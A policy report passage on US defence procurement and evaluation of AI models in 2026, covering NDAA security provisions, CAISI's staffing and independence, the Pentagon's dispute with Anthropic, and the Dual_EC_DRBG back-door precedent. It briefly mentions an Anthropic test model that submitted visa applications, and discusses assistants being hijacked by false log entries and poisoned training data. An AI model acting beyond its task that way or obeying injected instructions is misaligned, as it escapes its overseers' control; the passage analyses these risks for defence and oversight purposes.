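*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the defense secretary to write a general security framework for such contracts. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The secretary must then amend the department's procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, store or host AI for the department have to follow it. The strictest rules are for the most capable systems and should give them protection similar to what national security systems receive. The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

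The section directs the secretary to draw on NIST's 800-series security publications as far as feasible, but it does not name CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, will therefore influence the contracts through documents rather than test results. The protected technology includes software for evaluating whether a system is trustworthy. That seems wise, because anyone who stole the test tasks could train a model to pass them.

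The department is supposed to build the framework on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. On 13 July 2026 the department's chief information officer suspended the scheme's move to its second phase, according to a memorandum from the Department of War (2026). Buyers may still ask contractors to assess themselves, and contractors must still meet NIST's baseline standard. But self-assessment is a weaker basis for an AI framework than an outside check.

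The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, however, would limit the use of certain standard contract clauses for commercial products, as Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Most frontier models are commercial products, so the scope of that limit could decide whether the department can apply its new AI security clauses to them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list other proposals in the House and Senate drafts, including some on using AI agents at scale and on competition in AI procurement. In mid-November the bill still faced what Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called an "uncertain and politically complicated future", with little time left before control of Congress changed.

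Pentagon buyers already have standard language for a different concern, the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the department's procurement policy office, issued templates for enforcing those principles in purchases. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on DefenseScoop's account of the memo, describes three: one for choosing the transparency requirements, one listing the documents bidders must supply, and one with contract language. The underlying rules come from M-26-04, a White House budget office memorandum that directs agencies to treat the principles as material to payment and to support terminating the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

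These rules don't set a standard for hijacking, and even a strictly neutral model could obey a false log entry. They also don't apply to national security systems, though the memorandum encourages agencies to use them there where practicable. For existing contracts, agencies must add the terms before extending the period of performance, but only "to the extent practicable".

One part of M-26-04 could still help with security, because a vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose its own filters, fine-tuning and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). The Army could then check how closely the product resembles the version CAISI tested. If the reseller has removed a filter or retrained the model, the Army would know which tests to repeat. The templates would be much more useful to a defence buyer if they included requests for this information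 whenever it affected security, and for the vendor's hijacking results.

### Approving the system for use

Before soldiers use the assistant, an official has to accept the remaining risk. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 Act should eventually give that official a common standard. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team headed by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must develop an assessment framework for the department's models, with standards for performance, documentation, testing and security. The main deadlines are:

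- 1 June 2026 to set up the team
- 1 January 2027 to name the organisations that lead on particular uses of AI
- 1 June 2027 to finish the framework
- 1 January 2028 to assess all major AI systems

The section requires procedures for using assessments by other executive agencies "to fulfill requirements under the framework". It doesn't name CAISI or NIST, and the team members it lists are all defence offices, although the secretary may add other parts of the department. But CAISI belongs to another executive agency, so its results could count towards an approval. This is the clearest legal route from an institute's test to a defence purchase, and how useful it is will depend on the team's procedures.

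Defence buyers could reasonably rely on an institute's result for whatever the fielded system has in common with the tested model. If the model and its settings are the same, the Army might be able to use CAISI's hacking scores instead of repeating an expensive capability test. It would still have to test the assistant with its own logs, tools and permissions, and test it again if fine-tuning might have changed the model's behaviour. A poor result should also count for more than a good one, because a successful hijacking shows that an attack exists, while a clean result covers only the attacks that testers tried.

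To count as "major", a system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and meet tests of importance and use. Systems used only for research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users but do very consequential work. A model that helps 40 analysts choose targets might escape the compulsory assessment that a popular scheduling assistant receives. Counting users is easy, but it's a poor measure of danger. The department could still choose to assess small systems that support the use of force.

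The other difficulty is time. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, while the assessments aren't due until 2028. In June the president gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to revise procurement so they can quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors. It is unclear how that review fits with the team's slower work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already argued in a January AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official under that instruction will be tempted to treat an institute's report as a complete approval, because it is the only evidence available by the deadline.

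U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets a shorter deadline for security, giving the department until mid-June 2026 to adopt a policy on AI threats that include malicious instructions in inputs, jailbreaks and model tampering. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The secretary had to consult "other appropriate Federal agencies", which allows a role for CAISI but does not guarantee one. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its security practices, including the risk from employees' use of unauthorised or foreign models.

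### Monitoring after delivery

An institute can warn a buyer about new attacks long after the purchase. In the red-teaming contest, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If CAISI reports a new attack on one of the most robust models, an office using a weaker model should assume it is exposed and test the attack on its own system that week. A report of an attack on a weak model is less urgent.

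The Army, as the buyer, has to do the rest, because only it can see what the assistant does with its logs. It should keep a small set of tests, including attacks that failed before, and rerun them after every update. It should also record unusual tool use, such as a log-reading assistant starting to look up personnel files. Someone needs the authority to disconnect the assistant from other systems without waiting for the supplier's explanation. Because all 300 assistants are identical, the Army should restrict all of them after a warning from one depot.

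Programme offices may lack somewhere to test, since few have a realistic copy of their own network. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a central register for fiscal 2027 of government, academic and private test facilities that the military could use, along with regional hubs. The proposal was not specifically about AI, but it could help a small office find somewhere to test attacks on its AI assistant without endangering real records.

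### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in March 2026 tests how well institute cooperation survives a dispute between a developer and its largest potential customer. The dispute, over contract terms, had peaked in February. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the department's directive on autonomous weapons featured prominently in the dispute. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to control each action.

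Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The dispute was still open in October. By then Anthropic had asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear its challenge, which a company normally does after a smaller panel has ruled against it.

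The Pentagon argues that commanders and elected officials should decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out. It says a supplier that can restrict its product for its own reasons might do so during an operation. Anthropic argues that supply-chain powers exist to stop adversaries from sabotaging equipment, and that the government used them to punish a company for its views. It also argues that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person.

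The Pentagon is surely entitled to buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms. But a disagreement over terms seems a weak reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur, and doing so also discourages other defence contractors from using its products. Interruptions are a real concern, but a buyer can address them more directly by running its own copy of the model and controlling the updates.

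Institute findings could have helped with part of this argument. Testers can measure how often a model mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry, and how much worse it does in fog or when an enemy has painted the vehicle, but they can't decide what error rate would justify removing the human operator. They could also check whether a supplier can change a deployed model remotely. Public accounts attribute the designation to the contract dispute, not to a finding by CAISI or the TRAINS Taskforce. A classified risk assessment might have used such a finding, but there is no public evidence of this.

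The June export controls on Anthropic's models, by contrast, did follow from a finding about weak safeguards. A cautious developer might conclude from the two episodes that giving any part of the government a detailed list of its models' weaknesses is unwise. If the relationship sours, the government could cite an old report about a repaired flaw as evidence that the company was always a risk.

So far the fear doesn't appear to have stopped cooperation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI two months after the designation. Anthropic seems to have kept working with the institute while suing the Defense Department, since it presumably supplied the version of Mythos Preview that CAISI tested without its outer safeguards. Refusing to cooperate can also hurt a company, because without independent results it has less to show a judge or a customer when an official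 calls its product unsafe.

The damage may be harder to see, because a developer can honour its agreement by supplying the model while withholding the internal security information and early warnings it used to volunteer. CAISI would still complete its tests but would find fewer of the defects that defence buyers need to know about. The government could reduce that risk by promising in the testing agreements that any official who relies on an institute's finding to exclude a supplier will first identify the finding and let the company respond. In an urgent case, the official could suspend use of the product immediately and hear the company's response within days. The Pentagon could still reject a supplier's terms, but officials could not secretly use the supplier's cooperation against it.

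## Placing institute staff in defence working groups

Many of the obstacles to sharing would shrink if testers and defence officials worked together every day. An institute can send staff to a defence working group, lend a specialist to a defence agency, or test models in a mixed team. A government can also change whom the institute reports to, which may affect its work more than any posting. There are few public examples of American civilian testers working inside defence bodies, so part of the case for and against this rests on reasoning or on experience in other fields.

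### Five ways to connect the staff

A liaison officer stays on the institute's staff but spends much of the week at a defence agency, passing questions and answers between the two. The NSA and GCHQ have long exchanged such officers. If CAISI stationed one at the CDAO, the officer might hear that an Army office was about to buy an assistant built on a model CAISI had tested. The officer would have no authority over the hosts, who could ask the officer to leave a meeting.

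Defence staff hold part-time seats on the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. Placing CAISI staff in a defence working group is harder. The Pentagon team writing the assessment framework for AI models is limited to the department's own offices, so a CAISI scientist would probably have to attend as an outside adviser.

An employee on a full-time detail works under the host agency's supervision for months. The Comptroller General, who rules on how agencies may spend their money, decided in 1985 that an agency generally can't lend staff free of charge, because it would be spending its own appropriation on another agency's work. The ruling made exceptions for work that also serves the lender's purposes and for details that cost almost nothing. CAISI could therefore probably lend the NSA a tester for free to help examine models, but not to write the NSA's budget.

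In a joint test team, institute and defence staff plan and run tests together, as in the taskforce's red-teaming exercises. When the reporting line changes, the whole institute reports to a new superior, as when Britain moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each form. A written agreement can change most of these terms.

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | What the person may take home | Who controls the result |
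|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer | The institute | The institute | Whatever the host agrees to release | Each side controls its own documents |
| Part-time seat | Each member's agency | The chair sets the agenda; each agency instructs its member | Papers that the group allows members to share | The group, under its charter |
| Full-time detail | Normally the host | The host | Skills and general lessons; documents only with permission | The host |
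| Joint test team | Each side pays its own staff | Both sides, under a test plan | The team's logs, unless secrecy rules or the agreement prevent it | Both sides, if they agreed on this beforehand |
| New reporting line | The existing budget, until the legislature changes it | The new superior | Staff stay at the institute, so the question doesn't arise | The institute writes the report; the superior may decide who sees it |

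### What the institute and the defence agency gain

The obvious benefits of placing institute staff in defence working groups are faster sharing and more context about the systems being tested, although these benefits are supported mostly by argument. In the hypothetical case of the maintenance log, CAISI needed the developer's consent before it could send the Army its working prompts. A CAISI scientist on detail to the Army office would have noticed the danger when she first saw the assistant's design, and could have suggested removing its permission to send messages. She would also have learned what the assistant was connected to, which CAISI's testers couldn't know.

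An institute employee placed in a defence working group would still remember the developer's confidential results, and a rule about documents can't stop those results from influencing her advice on suppliers.

Access to classified knowledge is better documented, though the best example comes from encryption. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher called DES, which NIST's predecessor adopted as a federal standard. The NSA influenced the cipher's substitution tables, and outsiders suspected it of hiding a weakness there. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had known about the method all along and kept it secret. The agency's secret knowledge had therefore protected the public, but outsiders had no way to tell for more than a decade. The NSA had also favoured a shorter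 key, which eventually let people break DES by trying every key.

Staff who sit close to decision-makers can also influence requirements. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI. It also noted that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Leung's second job may help explain why ministers listen to UK AISI, but it can't explain the difference in reported vulnerabilities, which probably has more to do with staff and money.

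### What postings cost

A Top Secret clearance may take more than six months, so an institute that applies for one only when a defence group asks for help will usually be too late. Citizenship can also be an obstacle. British defence bodies reserve some posts for British citizens, but UK AISI also recruits foreign citizens. An American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which The Indian Express reprinted from The New York Times. CAISI is less likely to face this problem because it employs only American citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

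Lost staff time is a bigger problem for CAISI. The centre doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but two press accounts allow a rough estimate. The Indian Express put UK AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, and Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI. CAISI would then have at most about 33 people, and five full-time details would take at least 15% of them. The share of technical staff would be higher, for example 20% if 25 of the 33 were technical. These percentages could be too high, because UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff alone. If its total staff were 150, CAISI could have up to 50 people, and five details might take only 10%.

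CAISI has 33 people in six teams, an average of 5.5 per team. Lending five people to defence working groups would remove nearly a whole team, such as the one that tests AI models' hacking skills. The host agency would normally reimburse their salaries, but no team was hiring at the end of September.

The specialist may also return with knowledge that they aren't allowed to share with uncleared colleagues but can still use to choose better tests.

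Pressure on findings is harder to measure. A tester seconded to a defence agency who hopes for a permanent job there has a reason not to embarrass the agency, and may soften a result without being told to.

Developers may also distrust an institute whose staff keep moving into defence agencies. This would be a problem for UK AISI, which relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The evidence for this distrust is weak so far. UK AISI has hired from intelligence agencies, yet in April it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing. The NSA had been on CAISI's taskforce from the start, yet the Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may accept defence links they know about and object more strongly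 to ones they discover later.

Placements in defence working groups could also put off recruits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that government struggles to hire testers because they can easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some of those who accept the lower pay want to publish their work or would rather not help a spy agency. It is unclear how many would refuse, but losing even two or three good candidates would matter to a centre of about 30 people.

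### NIST, the NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has relied on the NSA for expertise before, and the worst result was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST later had to withdraw. Congress wanted a civilian agency in charge of security standards for unclassified federal computers, so the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST that responsibility and told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

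Two years later NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum that gave the NSA a larger role. NIST agreed to request the NSA's help on all matters concerning cryptographic algorithms. The agencies also set up a technical working group with three members from each, so NIST's members could not outvote the NSA's. The General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, objected that this seemed to go beyond the consultation the Act intended. A 2002 law then made it mandatory for NIST to consult several agencies, including the NSA, partly so that its standards complement those for national security systems, but NIST does not have to follow their advice.

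In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. Encryption programs make their keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The NSA had supplied one of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was far slower than the other three.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It calculates the point *sQ*, drops 16 bits from its horizontal coordinate and outputs the rest. It then calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

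This is secure only if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Suppose whoever chose them kept a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. An eavesdropper who has *e* and sees one full output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *e* gives *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which contains the next secret number. With a little more output, the eavesdropper can tell which possibility is right and then predict everything the generator produces.

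The NSA had supplied *P* and *Q*. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the standards project where *Q* came from. According to correspondence that NIST later released, the colleague answered that the NSA had rejected generating it in a way others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST published the method anyway. The standard included instructions for generating other values of *P* and *Q*, but companies that wanted federal certification had to use the published ones.

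Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the possible back door at a conference in August 2007 but did not accuse the NSA of building one. NIST kept the method in the standard for six more years. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to influence commercial encryption standards. The Times connected the programme with Dual_EC_DRBG and reported that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the method. It dropped the method from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

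The NSA has never admitted to a back door. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, later called the agency's failure to drop support for the method after 2007 "regrettable". Others could also exploit the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that an intruder had replaced the product's *Q* with another, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

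NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 with the help of seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more openly with outside researchers. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when warranted. It also told NIST to review its legal duty to consult the NSA, which remains in law, and to seek changes if the duty hindered independent work.

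### How well the precedent fits model testing

CAISI belongs to the same parent agency and has the same imbalance of expertise with the NSA. The NSA still defends networks and breaks into them. Outsiders can't check its secret benchmark for models, just as they couldn't check where *Q* came from. A CAISI scientist who doubted the benchmark's threshold could easily end up in Kelsey's position, asking a good question that a colleague isn't allowed to answer.

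The committee's advice on expertise also applies directly. CAISI needs staff who understand a test well enough to reject a defence agency's reading of it. Detailing one of them to the agency takes that person away from CAISI for a time, though they may return with a better understanding of how the agency thinks.

But a model test differs from an encryption standard. Companies built Dual_EC_DRBG into their products, where it could leave users exposed for years, whereas a test score isn't part of any product and soon goes out of date. The developer can also rerun a test on its own model, and UK AISI or a university can test the model once it is on sale. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on standards, but no public law requires CAISI to consult the NSA about its evaluations.

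Model testing is more vulnerable in one respect. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because NIST had published the whole method. If an official persuaded CAISI to leave an alarming result out of a report, outsiders would have nothing to examine. They might find the same danger themselves, but they wouldn't know that CAISI had found it first.

### CAISI's leaders and their superiors in 2026

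CAISI had little chance to resist pressure in 2026 because it rarely had a settled leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Fall had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and a vice president at MITRE, so CAISI briefly had a director with experience in defence research. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary.

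NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November. The centre officially reports directly to the NIST director, so Raman was formally his own supervisor. If a defence agency disputed a CAISI finding, he would have to defend it while also running the rest of NIST.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article didn't name. Reuters, citing The Information, had reported in October that three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, and it is unclear whether the three officials have moved. A White House official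 said CAISI's leaders needed to be brought closer because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Cairncross, who would help supervise the three officials under this plan, was among those who told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

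The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, but the leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

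Michael's task matters most for sharing. He is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. He also holds the Pentagon post that would receive contractors' reports under Senator Gillibrand's June bill. If the system works as planned, a senior defence official would hear of many findings directly from developers, and CAISI might depend on him to pass them on. The published descriptions of the charter don't include a role for CAISI in the system. Michael could easily add one, since developers are already supposed to report control incidents to CAISI voluntarily.

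### Political pressure and political weight

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, which the government largely trusts to police itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But the White House has shown that it is willing to interfere in the centre's staffing, by removing a director over a former employer, and in its publications, through the June instruction.

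Others hope that placing CAISI closer to the president will bring it prominence and money, and they have some evidence for this. CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took it off the market in June, and Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers and several cabinet members had far more. If CAISI's staff had worked closer to the president, they might at least have been asked what they had found.

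Kratsios, one of the two men who would supervise CAISI's senior officials, told the House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The bill to give the centre a basis in law would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. By November, its annual allocation hadn't risen.

CAISI was never strongly independent, since the commerce secretary is also a political appointee. The danger in the new arrangement is that an informal request from a White House adviser may leave no record, whereas with an official reporting line, Congress knows whom to question when a finding disappears.

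The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that the director of an enlarged CAISI be, by law, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could submit threat assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's deputies. The director could still come under pressure, but keeping an urgent finding from the president would be harder. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department instead. Moving it to the Defense Department would largely solve the problem of sharing with defence buyers, but the buyers' own department would then run the tests, and developers and allied institutes would have good reason to share less with it.

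### Safeguards for postings

Written terms are the simplest safeguard. They can specify the staff member's tasks and supervisor, which documents they may bring back to the institute, and which body decides on publication. They should also specify whether the staff member may use developers' confidential results while working for the host. A developer would then know about a posting before sending its next model. But an institute can concede too much in the terms, as NIST did in 1989, and the terms have no effect on requests that bypass them.

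A right to record dissent would let some readers see pressure on institute staff. American intelligence agencies already have this right in their joint estimates. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau used it to reject the majority's view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public version attributed that view to "most analysts", without naming the bureau or giving its reasons. A CAISI scientist's dissent in a classified report could be left out of the public summary in the same way, but an inspector general or cleared congressional staff would still find it in the full text.

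Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. A scientist who has tested a company's unreleased model under a confidential agreement could stay out of any purchase involving that company or its rivals. That would protect the developer better than a promise not to use what the scientist has read. But there are so few large developers that an experienced tester might have to stay out of nearly every purchase. Recusal could also have been a milder response to Burns's history at Anthropic. Under federal ethics rules, employees are already generally expected to stay out of specific matters involving a company they worked for in the past year. Having a director who couldn't work on Anthropic's models would have been awkward for CAISI, but it would have let the centre keep Burns.

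Kratsios has suggested that experts come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Fixed terms would also suit staff detailed to defence agencies, because someone who knows when they will return is less likely to adopt the host's interests. The host could still offer them a job at the end of the term. The term has to be long enough to allow for clearance delays. If a scientist on a one-year detail waits seven months for a clearance, only five months remain for classified work. CAISI could avoid this delay by getting several people cleared before anyone asks for them, though it would pay for some clearances it never uses.

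CAISI could ask for a defence specialist in return for each person it lends. It would then lose no staff overall, and an NSA analyst who spent a year at CAISI would learn how it obtained its results and why developers worry about who sees them. The exchange would not by itself protect CAISI's independence, because NSA staff also took part in NIST's work on random numbers, and too few people at NIST could overrule them. Before CAISI accepts such an analyst, it should have at least one of its own staff on the same team who can repeat the analyst's work.
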